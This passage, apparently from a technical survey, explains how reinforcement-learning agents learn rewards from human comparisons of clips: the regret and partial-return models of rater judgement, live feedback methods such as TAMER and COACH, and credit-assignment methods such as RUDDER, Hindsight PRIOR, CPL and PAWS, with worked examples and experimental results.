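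A later paper by Knox and colleagues illustrates the difference between partial return and regret with two clips from a task in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Each clip lasts two steps, so both have a partial return of −2, but their regrets are 4 and 0. These numbers arise if the agent walks away from the goal in one clip and towards it in the other. Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal, where the best possible return is −5. After two steps away, the agent is seven steps from the goal, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. After two steps towards it, the agent is three steps from the goal, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A rater who followed partial return would be equally likely to choose either clip, while one who followed regret would choose the clip that moves towards the goal about 98% of the time.

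The accounts can also predict opposite preferences. In an example from the 2022 paper, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but not yet hitting it, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash is penalised, while the second includes the penalty for the scrape.

### Luck, history and outcomes

When actions have random effects, a rater could judge either the decision or the result. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, and it scores badly under regret either way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats judgement by result as a separate account of what raters judge, called *change in expected return*. This measure adds the rewards in the clip to the change in $V^*$ from the clip's first state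 to its last, so buying a winning ticket scores well. Without randomness, the measure ranks clips exactly as regret does.

In other accounts, a step has no fixed worth. In the Preference Transformer model, the reward for a step can depend on what came before it, and some steps count for more than others. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the reward for a step depend on how the clip turns out.

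### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Suppose a rater follows one of these formulas and compares every possible pair of clips an unlimited number of times. The formula is *identifiable* if the rater's answers always contain enough information to work out which policies are best. Knox and colleagues proved that regret is identifiable and that partial return in general is not.

If people rank clips by regret, clips made up entirely of best choices tie for first place because they have zero regret, and every other clip ranks lower. The top-ranked clips therefore show which actions are best in each state.

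Partial return can fail this test when the task involves a gamble. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble gains 0.5 on average, so it is worth taking, but it would lose 0.5 on average if the prize were 9. A rater who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so we can't tell from the answers whether the agent should gamble. A rater who follows regret prefers both the winning and losing clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, and prefers the safe clip to both when it is 9.

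Random errors help the partial return model here in principle, because their frequency indicates how far apart two rewards are. With the logistic formula, a rater would choose safety over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons for a prize of 11 and once in 8,000 for a prize of 9. Measuring that difference would take an impractical number of labels. In ten simulated grid tasks, a risky square gave a reward of either 1,000 or -50 with equal probability. Learning from 3,000 partial-return labels never produced a near-optimal policy in these tasks, with or without errors in the labels, while learning from regret labels always did.

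Under the partial return model, comparisons between clips of equal length also don't show whether a constant has been added to every reward, and that constant can change the best policy when attempts vary in length. If each clip is a single step, the comparisons don't show how heavily to discount later rewards either.

These theorems describe idealised raters. They show that judgements based on regret would be more informative, but experiments are needed to find out whether people judge this way.

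### Fifty raters and a delivery van

In Knox and colleagues' human study, a van moved around a 10 by 10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the attempt. Each move scored −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick road, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. The experimenters recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught them these rules as sums of money, and let them practise driving. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long. The study excluded 58 of the 143 people for failing a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip with a sheep collision to one without. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 comparisons.

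Regret predicted raters' answers better than partial return did. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons was 0.573 for regret and 0.620 for partial return, against 0.693 for guessing. The differences are modest, since these losses correspond to giving the rater's actual answer a probability of roughly 0.56, 0.54 and 0.50. When the difference in partial return between two clips was held fixed, raters still tended to prefer the clip whose state improved more from start to finish.

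A more flexible formula, with separate weights for the three parts of regret, reached a loss of 0.548. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the value of the final state and −0.53 for the value of the first. Those weights would be 1 and −1 under regret, and both 0 under partial return. The raters thus cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the money it made on the way, but they only half corrected for how good its starting position was.

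To compare how many labels the regret and partial return models needed, the experimenters split the comparisons into groups and used each model to learn a reward from each group. With groups of about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With groups of about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. In 100 simulated tasks, each model learned from labels that followed its own formula. With 100 comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy in 90 tasks and the partial return model in 80.

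The choice of clips in the human comparison helped the partial return model. After a first round of data collection, the experimenters added clips that ended early because the model had done so badly without them. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, partial return scored −12.7 without those clips, and regret scored 0.999. The first round also deliberately included many pairs on which the two formulas gave different answers, so they may disagree less often in practice than they did in this comparison.

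Regret is also harder to compute than partial return, because it depends on the best possible behaviour under each reward that the learning algorithm considers. The study approximated this behaviour using policies prepared in advance, for a reward that was a weighted sum of six features. Assuming regret when the labels followed partial return also worked less well than assuming partial return when the labels followed regret. The 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues suggests why the usual method, which assumes partial return, often works even if raters judge by regret. In that case the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which can serve as a reward, though errors in the approximation can cause failures.

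### Getting raters to follow a formula

A designer can try to get people to follow the formula that the algorithm assumes, instead of searching for the one they already follow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, mostly on the van task. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, taught raters to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

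The table shows how often raters chose the clip that the intended formula ranked higher.

| Intervention | Intended formula | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same task | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
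| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The column without intervention also supports the regret account. In all four experiments, raters who weren't steered agreed with regret more often than with partial return.

Showing raters the quantity worked well but has no practical use, because it requires the true reward that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Training raters is practical, but training in regret did not carry over to a new task with spaceships and asteroids. Raters trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return, and they rated their ability to judge the quantity lower (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7). They nevertheless agreed more with the rule they had learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame fatigue, and suggest teaching raters to judge regret by intuition instead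 of calculation. In a version of the van task with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to encourage raters to judge by change in expected return moved their answers significantly towards regret instead.

Getting raters to follow the intended formula doesn't guarantee a good reward either. On the van task, training raters to use partial return raised their agreement with that formula to 75.5%, but the rewards learned from their answers were poor. The paper concludes that all the training helped reward learning, but its detailed results list this case as a failure. The likely cause is the missing constant described above, since adding 50 artificial comparisons with clips that reached the destination early improved the results.

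The training and question experiments had only nine or ten raters in each group. Each rater supplied about 50 comparisons, and the significance tests treated each comparison as a separate data point, so a few unusual raters could have influenced the results. Nobody in these experiments rated a robot, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name robotics as a next step.

### Can a rater recognise the best decision?

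An obvious objection to regret is that it assumes raters know the best decision, which they need to know to judge how far another decision fell short of it. People often want a learned policy because they don't know the best decision themselves. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption will hold less well where raters lack expertise. They compare it to the common assumption in imitation learning that people can demonstrate a task almost perfectly.

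Their experiment is the better reply. They designed the van task so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out from most squares. Regret still predicted raters' answers better than partial return did, which suggests that raters need only a rough sense of whether the van is making progress. Judging by partial return would also be demanding, because raters would have to ignore everything they can foresee happening after the clip ends.

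The reply is weaker for robots. The van's raters had learned the rules and practised, so their mistakes were probably scattered. A person watching a robot arm might make the same mistake every time, for example by marking down an unfamiliar grip that actually holds better. Regret computed from the true best policy would then misdescribe that person's answers, and collecting more of them wouldn't help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention an alternative, the *bootstrapped return* model of Marklund and Van Roy, which doesn't require the rater to judge future prospects by the best policy or to know how the environment works.

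### Praise and blame while the agent acts

People can also rate an agent live, by pressing a button for good or bad as it moves. Each signal then arrives late, and the agent has to work out which action it was about. TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, handles this by spreading the signal over recent steps. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, give the rule for a version with deep neural networks. If a step lasted from time $t_s$ to $t_e$ and the signal came at $t_f$, its weight is the probability that the signal refers to that step:

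$$w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} f(u)\, du$$

Here $f$ is the assumed distribution of the person's delay, which Warnell and colleagues set as uniform between 0.2 and 4 seconds. Suppose the signal comes at 10 seconds. A step from 8 to 8.5 seconds gets a weight of 0.5/3.8 ≈ 0.13. A step from 9.5 to 10 seconds gets only 0.08, because its last 0.2 seconds are too recent for anyone to have reacted to them. A step that ended more than 4 seconds before the signal gets a weight of zero.

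The network $\hat H(s,a)$ learns to predict the signal $h$ by minimising $w\,[\hat H(s,a) - h]^2$. A single press of the button pulls the predictions for good and bad steps in the window towards the same value, so only repeated signals in different situations can separate them. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding up future feedback. Fifteen minutes of human feedback was enough to train an agent that beat its trainers at the Atari game Bowling.

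MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner behaved before. This contradicts TAMER's assumption that a given action in a given state deserves the same feedback throughout training. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, and people scored its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average score was 9.8 when the step was an improvement on bad behaviour, −18.3 when the dog had been passable before, and −10.8 when it had been good.

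MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that human feedback resembles the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$, which changes with the current policy. In the earlier drawer example, with returns of 8 for pulling and 3 for letting go, pulling had an advantage of 2 when the arm pulled 60% of the time. At 95%, its advantage is only 0.25, so praise should fade as the arm learns. The advantage can also change sign. A weak tug that leads to a return of 5 has an advantage of 1.5 when the arm usually lets go and its expected return is 3.5, but −2.75 once the expected return reaches 7.75. The tug's optimal advantage, on which regret depends, is −3 in both cases. Comparing two clips side by side should make ratings depend less on the current policy, because a standard that the rater applies equally to both clips doesn't affect which one the rater prefers.

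If a trainer gradually praises a good action less, TAMER can unlearn it, because the feedback it predicts for that action also falls. MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, uses the person's signal directly as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy in proportion to it, so weak praise causes a small change and silence causes none. They used it to teach five behaviours to a wheeled TurtleBot robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, during which the robot makes 6 to 24 more decisions. COACH therefore applies each signal to a decision a fixed number of steps back, and with decreasing strength to the decisions before that.

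If the signal equals the advantage, the basic update rule leads to a policy that no small change can improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless reports that COACH can perform poorly under advantage feedback, and also when people reward outcomes or indicate the right action. The paper proves that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under all three kinds of feedback.

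## How one rating is divided among many steps

When a person praises or scolds an agent as it acts, the timing of the feedback gives a rough clue to which action prompted it. When the person instead rates a finished clip, the timing doesn't help, so the training algorithm needs another way to decide how much of the rating to assign to each step. Researchers call this problem *temporal credit assignment*.

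### Three divisions of one segment

Suppose a segment from the drawer task has three steps and the reward model gives it a total of 1.5. The table shows three ways to divide that total. In the last row, the arm waits instead of pulling, and waiting is worth 0 in every column.

| Step | Rising | Equal | Front-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves to the handle | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Fingers close on the handle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
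| Arm pulls, drawer slides | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total if the arm waits instead of pulling | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

All three divisions fit comparisons of the complete segment with unrelated ones equally well, but they train different policies. Pulling adds to the total in the first two columns, but in the third, an arm that has closed its fingers on the handle gets a higher total by waiting than by pulling.

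The ambiguity has an exact form. List every combination of state and action, and let the vector $x_i$ record how often each one occurs in the first segment of comparison $i$, minus how often it occurs in the second. If $r$ is the list of rewards, the difference between the two sums is $x_i \cdot r$. Now add some change $\delta$ to the rewards. If

$$x_i \cdot \delta = 0 \quad \text{for every comparison } i,$$

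then no prediction changes and the loss stays the same. With $d$ combinations and $n$ comparisons, there are at least $d - n$ independent changes of this kind. For 1,000 combinations and 200 comparisons, that is at least 800. Labelling the same pairs again without any errors would not rule out a single one.

Dividing a rating wrongly among steps can do harm even if the recorded trajectories are ranked correctly. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an agent that learns from recordings and can join the start of one to the end of another that passes through the same state. One step is truly worth 2, but the reward model gives it 3, so a joined path through this step appears better than the best recorded path, although it is really worse. No rater had seen the joined path, so no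 label could correct the mistake. As a remedy, Tu and colleagues begin training mainly by imitating recordings with a high predicted total, and gradually give more weight to the values of single steps.

### What narrows the choice

Overlapping segments help a great deal. If a rater compares the arm that pulls with the arm that waits, the first two steps cancel, and a preference for pulling rules out the third column of the table. Ideally the data would contain many pairs that differ in a single step, but people find such pairs hard to judge. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare clips with known true rewards, and the answers matched the true ranking less often as the clips' total rewards got closer. Overlap also can't separate the rewards of two steps that always occur together. If every recorded arm that reaches the handle also closes its fingers, the labels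 constrain only the sum of those two rewards.

The usual reward model also assumes that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action. A step must then get the same reward in every segment that contains it, which leaves fewer ways to divide a rating. This helps less in a robot task with continuous positions, where hardly any step occurs twice. The assumption is also wrong if a rater's opinion of a step depends on what came before or after it.

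Neural networks partly fill these gaps because they tend to give similar steps similar rewards. This is reasonable for most of a reaching movement, but less so when a few millimetres can determine whether a grip holds or slips.

A network fitted to summed rewards often divides the total almost equally among the steps. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the learned rewards within segments of a simulated task in which an arm puts a lid on a box. The learned rewards were nearly constant, while the true rewards varied a lot. In a peg-pulling task, more than 40% of steps had a true reward below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the learned rewards clustered around 0.4 to 0.5. Tu and colleagues likewise found only minor differences between the rewards of different steps.

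Gao, Shi and colleagues suggest that the loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one has the higher total. This can't be the whole explanation, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between the totals widens. A more likely cause is that each comparison pushes the rewards of all the steps in a segment by the same amount, as in the gradient step worked out for the drawer. The steps get different rewards only if other comparisons push them differently, and a few hundred labels may not include enough such comparisons.

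*DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that treats all steps in a segment equally. It trains a network to give a high score to every step of the preferred segment and a low score to every step of the other. A good step in a losing segment then counts as bad, unless it also appears in winning segments. They therefore added a second version that accounts for whether a step belongs to the better or the worse segment of its pair.

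### Rewarding changes in the predicted return

The problem is older than learning from comparisons. In many tasks the agent receives a single true reward at the end, and it has to work out which of its earlier actions earned it. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a recurrent network, which reads the steps in order and keeps a memory of them, to predict the final return. The reward for each step is then the change in the prediction:

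$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

where $g_t$ is the predicted return after step $t$. Suppose that the prediction for the drawer is 0.2 at the start, 0.3 once the gripper reaches the handle, 0.7 once the fingers close and 1.0 once the drawer slides. The three steps get rewards of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. If the fingers slip and the prediction drops from 0.7 to 0.2, that step gets −0.5, so the blame falls on the mistake itself. The rewards always add up to the last prediction minus the first, because the predictions in between cancel.

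RUDDER helps when rewards come late. In one comparison over 100 trials, increasing the delay from 10 to 35 made Q-learning, a standard algorithm, take nearly six times as long to learn, while RUDDER took about 9% longer. The returns in this test came from the environment, not from human raters.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes simpler rules for the same situation. One fits step rewards whose sum has the smallest squared error from the known return. Another fits the return using a random selection of the steps, which takes less computation but gives a less accurate estimate. A third gives each step an equal share of the return. This still favours helpful actions, because they occur in more of the successful trajectories and so receive larger shares on average.

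All these rules need a numerical return. A comparison shows only that one total is higher than another, so a method that learns from comparisons has to use the reward model's estimate of the total or change how the total depends on the steps.

### Giving some steps more weight

*Preference Transformer* (2023) does the latter, with a weighted sum of rewards that depend on the history of the segment so far. *PEARL* (2023), a later paper on robotic manipulation, gives the formula:

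$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t \; \hat r\big((s_1,a_1), \dots, (s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The weights come from an attention layer, which language models use to relate the words of a text to one another. For every pair of steps, the layer computes a score for how relevant one is to the other, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. A step's weight is the average share it receives. If a rater reacts to a dropped object, the moment of the drop can therefore receive a large weight, and the reward for a grasp can depend on how the arm approached the object.

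Weighting each step's reward helps the model fit human judgements better but doesn't remove the ambiguity. A weight of 0.5 on a reward of 0.8 contributes as much as a weight of 0.25 on a reward of 1.6, and the labels still cover only whole segments. *Preference Transformer* reports that large weights fall on events that were critical to people's decisions. It leaves using the weights in policy training to future work, so they help explain the labels but don't directly give the policy information about which steps matter.

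The reported gains over a plain sum depend heavily on implementation details. In the original comparison, on the mixed-quality recordings of a hopping robot with human labels, a plain reward network scored 11.6 and Preference Transformer scored 84.5. When Gao, Fang and colleagues reimplemented both for their paper on Hindsight Preference Learning, the scores were 64.3 and 77.4. They note that choices such as how to rescale the rewards can have a significant effect. Most of the original gap therefore had little to do with how the two models divided credit.

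Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, take the weights from a different network. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a world model to predict the next state from the steps so far. The world model also has attention layers, and the average attention that each step receives serves as its importance $\alpha_t$. The reward model's total for the segment, $\hat G$, is then divided in proportion to importance, and an extra term in the loss pulls each reward towards its share:

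$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \operatorname*{mean}_t \big(\hat r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2$$

If the total is 1.5 and the importance scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the targets are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.75. The idea is that the steps most useful for predicting what happens next are also the ones a person would notice when judging the clip.

With oracle labels, the method reached an average normalised success rate of 0.66 on six Meta-World tasks, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, the algorithm it builds on. On three locomotion tasks, it scored 0.59 and PEBBLE scored 0.48. Dividing the total equally among the steps did about as well as PEBBLE, so the gain came from the importance scores rather than from redistribution alone. On a task in which the arm opens a window, the method did better with 20% of its labels wrong than PEBBLE did with perfect labels. It also worked about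 as well with segments of 200 steps as with segments of 50. When Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the preference labels had almost no effect, the agent learned nothing.

They acknowledge that a step can matter to the world model without mattering to a person. The signs of the targets can also cause problems, because importance scores are never negative and so every target in a segment has the same sign as the segment's total. If an arm fumbles an object and then recovers in a segment with a positive total, the fumble may be very informative about what happens next and so receive a large positive target. Only the preference labels can then lower the fumble's reward.

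### Using one good demonstration

A demonstration contains what a comparison lacks, a good action at every step. Gao, Shi and colleagues use it to set the weights. For each step of a rated segment, their method finds the most similar step in an expert demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between the two. The weights are

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{-d_{t'}/\tau}}$$

and the preference model uses the weighted sum of the rewards. The parameter $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour similar steps. If three steps are at distances of 2, 1 and 0 from the demonstration, their weights are 0.04, 0.18 and 0.77 for $\tau = 0.7$, the best value in the experiments. For $\tau = 2$ they are 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, and for very large $\tau$ they are equal, which is the ordinary model.

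Training with one demonstration and 200 comparisons gave an average success rate of 69% across eight Meta-World tasks. The ordinary model averaged 42% and Preference Transformer 39%, but neither used the demonstration. The demonstration alone was not enough on a task in which the arm sweeps an object into a hole. Copying it succeeded 7% of the time and rewarding similarity to it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 64% when the demonstration was combined with comparisons.

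In the same experiments, Gao, Shi and colleagues also tried using the weights to redistribute the predicted total, as Hindsight PRIOR does, and success on three tasks fell from 48–75% to 33–38%. They suggest that the extra term in the loss conflicts with the preference labels. In a small test with 200 human labels per task, their method reached 56% success on the lid task and 70% on the sweeping task, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer.

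Steps that resemble the expert's demonstration get larger weights. A decisive mistake is usually unlike anything in the demonstration, so it gets a small weight and the model learns little from it. For the same reason, the model learns little from an unfamiliar way of doing the task, even one as good as the expert's.

### Averaging over possible futures

Chance makes the division harder, because a bad decision can turn out well. In an example that Gao, Fang and colleagues analyse, an agent can take a gamble that leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, or choose a safe option. The safe option is better on average. The data contain four comparisons:

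| Preferred segment | Other segment |
|---|---|
| Gamble, good state | Safe option |
| Gamble, good state | Safe option |
| Gamble, good state | Gamble, bad state |
| Safe option | Gamble, bad state |

If all rewards start at zero, each comparison initially raises the rewards of the preferred segment's steps and lowers those of the other segment's steps by equal amounts. The gamble's reward rises by this amount in each of the first two rows and falls by it in the last. In the third row, the gamble appears in both segments, so the changes cancel. Fitting therefore begins by rating the gamble above the safe option. The reward model could still correct this by giving all the credit to the good state and all the blame to the bad one, but the labels don't require this.

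Gao, Fang and colleagues fitted the summed model 500 times from different random starts. The model predicted all the labels correctly in every run, but in almost half of them it rated the gamble above the safe option.

Hindsight Preference Learning gives the gamble a separate reward for each way it can end. During fitting, the reward for a step depends on the state, the action and the steps that followed it. A win can then raise the reward for gambling and winning without making gambling look good in general. Before policy training, the method averages these rewards over the futures that are likely after that state and action:

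$$\hat r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future} \mid s,a}\big[\hat r(s,a,\text{future})\big]$$

If gambling is worth +1 when it wins and −1 when it loses, its average value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. The probabilities come from unrated recordings, which are usually much more plentiful than comparisons. Because a long future is hard to use as an input, a separate network first compresses it into a short list of numbers. In the gambling example, the method consistently rated the safe option higher.

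The method scored 83.0 on the recordings from the hopping robot with human labels, against 64.3 for a plain sum. The largest gain, also with human labels, was on a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen. The method scored 70.9 on that task, compared with 14.1 for a plain sum, 11.2 for Preference Transformer and 78.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. It also did better than the alternatives overall on the Meta-World tasks, where the labels came from the true return. Performance generally improved as the method looked further ahead, but only up to a point, probably because longer futures became too hard to compress accurately.

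The average describes what happened in the recordings, which may differ from what would happen under a better policy. If most of the recorded arms gripped a handle well and then pulled badly, a good grip will get a low reward even though a skilled arm could follow it with a good pull.

### Keeping the uncertainty

The methods so far all pick one division and train on it. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep a probability distribution over all possible step rewards. In their main version, the label is $y_i = \tfrac12$ if the first segment wins and $-\tfrac12$ if it loses, and its expected value equals the difference in total reward, $x_i \cdot r$. The best estimate of the rewards is then

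$$\hat r = M^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$$

and the uncertainty about them is proportional to $M^{-1}$. With $\lambda = 1$, suppose there has been one comparison between two three-step segments that share no steps. Each step of the winner gets an estimated reward of 0.07 and each step of the loser gets −0.07, so the method starts with equal shares too. But it also records how little it has learned. The variance of the difference between the two totals falls by 86%, while the variance of each single step's reward falls by only 14%.

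The algorithm uses this uncertainty to decide what to try. It draws two sets of rewards at random from the distribution, along with two estimates of how the environment works, and computes the best policy for each. It then runs both policies, and a rater says which trajectory was better. A step whose reward is still very uncertain will sometimes get a high value in the draw, and the agent will then try it. These trials supply the varied comparisons that a fixed data set may lack. Novoseller and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the policies converge to the best one if the raters' preferences follow the assumed formula.

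In simulated tests, the method performed almost as well as an algorithm that received the true reward at every step. Replacing the linear formula with more flexible models often improved the results. The labels came from noisy comparisons of the true return. The environments were tiny. One had six states and two actions, another had ten states and five actions, and the third used a 10 by 10 grid of positions and speeds for a car. The matrix $M$ has a row for every combination of state and action, so the basic method can't handle a robot arm with continuous positions.

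### Training a policy without step rewards

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), a 2024 method by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, omits the reward model. It assumes that raters follow regret, which compares sums of optimal advantages. If training includes a bonus for randomness with weight $\alpha$, the best policy satisfies $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. Replacing the advantages with log-probabilities gives a formula that involves only the policy, shown here without discounting:

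$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\alpha \sum_t \log \pi(a_t^1 \mid s_t^1) - \alpha \sum_t \log \pi(a_t^2 \mid s_t^2)\Big)$$

Fitting this formula to the labels trains the policy directly by supervised learning. The training makes actions in preferred segments more probable relative to actions in the other segments.

This removes one source of error, because there is no reinforcement learning step that could exploit a badly divided reward. But the labels still constrain only sums. A policy that gives the three recorded actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has the same sum of logarithms as one that gives them 0.125, 1 and 1, even though the first takes the last action only half the time and the second always takes it. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in each state, which rules out some divisions but far from all.

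Taranovic and colleagues keep a learned advantage but never use it on single steps. Their method, PAWS, fits an advantage model to comparisons in the usual way and adds up its outputs over each segment to get $A(\tau)$. The policy then imitates the recorded segments, with more weight on the better ones:

$$\max_\pi \sum_\tau e^{A(\tau)/\lambda} \sum_{t \in \tau} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Segment weighting gives all the actions in a segment the same weight, so it doesn't matter how the model divides the total advantage among them. With single-step weighting, the division can matter a great deal. Suppose the model happens to divide a two-step segment's total advantage of 2 into 5 and −3. With $\lambda = 1$, segment weighting gives both steps a weight of about 7.4. Single-step weighting gives the first step about 3,000 times as much weight as the second, a difference that the labels don't support.

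The parameter $\lambda$ sets how selective the policy is. Taranovic and colleagues choose it through the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the number of segments that meaningfully influence the policy. For example, four segments with advantages of 2, 1, 0 and −1 have an effective sample size of 2.1 when $\lambda = 1$. In the manipulation experiments, they fixed the effective sample size at 10% of the segments. In a test on three tasks, 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, but a considerably higher share worked better with 50 comparisons.

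### Whole-segment weights in the experiments

The main test of PAWS covered ten Meta-World tasks. The recordings for each task came in equal numbers from four policies, ranging from poor to expert. A program supplied the labels by summing the log-probabilities the expert policy gave to the recorded actions, so these oracle labels followed a form of regret. The table shows average success rates over ten runs per task. The methods in the last two rows use the same advantage models as PAWS but weight each step separately.

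| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all recordings | 46% | 57% |
| CPL | 43% | 68% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| PAWS, plain network | 51% | 78% |
| PAWS, transformer | 52% | 78% |
| Single-step weights, plain network | 40% | 67% |
| Single-step weights, transformer | 44% | 63% |

The most informative contrast is between PAWS and the single-step versions, because only the weighting differs. With 50 comparisons, single-step weights did worse than imitating all the recordings without using the labels. The type of network made little difference to PAWS.

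PAWS did not do best in every test. On the drawer task with 50 comparisons, it succeeded in 40% to 44% of attempts, while plain imitation succeeded in 54%. With 500 comparisons on the same task, CPL did slightly better than PAWS, at 79% against 75%. The reported figures are the peak of each method's smoothed performance during training, so they can't show whether a policy got worse with further training, which a study of overoptimisation would need to measure.

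If dividing the rating badly among steps causes the gap, the gap should grow with segment length, since a one-step segment leaves nothing to divide. Taranovic and colleagues varied the length and adjusted the number of comparisons to keep the amount of step data roughly equal. At a length of one, the two methods are identical. As segments got longer, the single-step version got sharply worse up to a length of about 16 and stayed poor after that, while PAWS changed much less.

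In a second test, the researchers trained the advantage model once on 64-step segments, then used shorter segments to update the policy. The success rate fell from 78.2% with the full segments to 75.8% with 32 steps, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. The advantage model was the same each time, so its totals were more useful for long segments like those it was trained on than for short ones.

They also checked whether the trained policies favoured the same steps as the expert. Within each segment, they ranked the steps by the probability each policy gave to the recorded action, then compared the trained policies' rankings with the expert's. A rank correlation of 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.22 for segment weights and 0.05 for single-step weights. Both are low, and on one task, pulling a lever, the correlation for segment weights was −0.26. PAWS therefore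 reached 78% success without recovering much of the expert's ranking of steps.

It could do so because each segment came from one policy, so its steps tended to be of similar quality, and a good total mostly identified a good policy to copy. The method's weakness is that it gives every step in a segment the same weight. If an arm approaches an object perfectly for 60 steps and drops it in the last four, the policy has to copy the drop along with the approach or ignore both. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they expect single-step weights to do better when the variation in quality comes from random noise added to individual actions, as it did in the data sets used to test several earlier methods, including CPL.

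In a small test with human labels, ten people each compared 50 pairs of clips for two tasks, and each of the ten training runs used one person's labels. On a door-opening task, PAWS with a plain network succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer, 74% for imitation and 56% for CPL. On a button-pressing task, it succeeded 56% of the time, and Preference Transformer was within a percentage point. The results are consistent with those from oracle labels, but two short tasks can't show how well the method works with large amounts of inconsistent human feedback.

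### Which rule for which data

Published scores don't show which rule is best overall. Preference Transformer beat a method with ordinary step estimates by 74% to 71% in the PAWS experiments, but lost to a plain sum by 39% to 42% in experiments by Gao, Shi and colleagues, which used different tasks, recordings and numbers of labels. How each rule works is a better guide, because each adds a particular piece of information that the labels lack, and the rule can only help if that information is correct.

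Weighting whole segments works well when quality is steady within each segment but varies between segments, as when people of differing skill have operated the same robot. A coarse rating is then enough to train fine-grained behaviour, because the recordings already contain the right actions at each step and the rating is needed only to pick them out. When good and bad actions mix within a segment, the rating has to be divided among the steps. A single expert demonstration is an easy way to do this if there is essentially one good way to do the task. If outcomes depend on luck and unrated recordings are plentiful, averaging over futures addresses the specific error introduced by a plain sum.

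RUDDER and the related rules fit tasks that report a numerical result for each attempt, such as the distance travelled. A distribution over step rewards is the most principled choice when the environment is small and the agent can choose its own trials. Attention weights, from either the preference model or a world model, require the least extra information from people, but they are based on the least direct evidence about which steps a rater cared about. A plain sum is still reasonable when there are enough comparisons, and they vary enough, to separate the steps.

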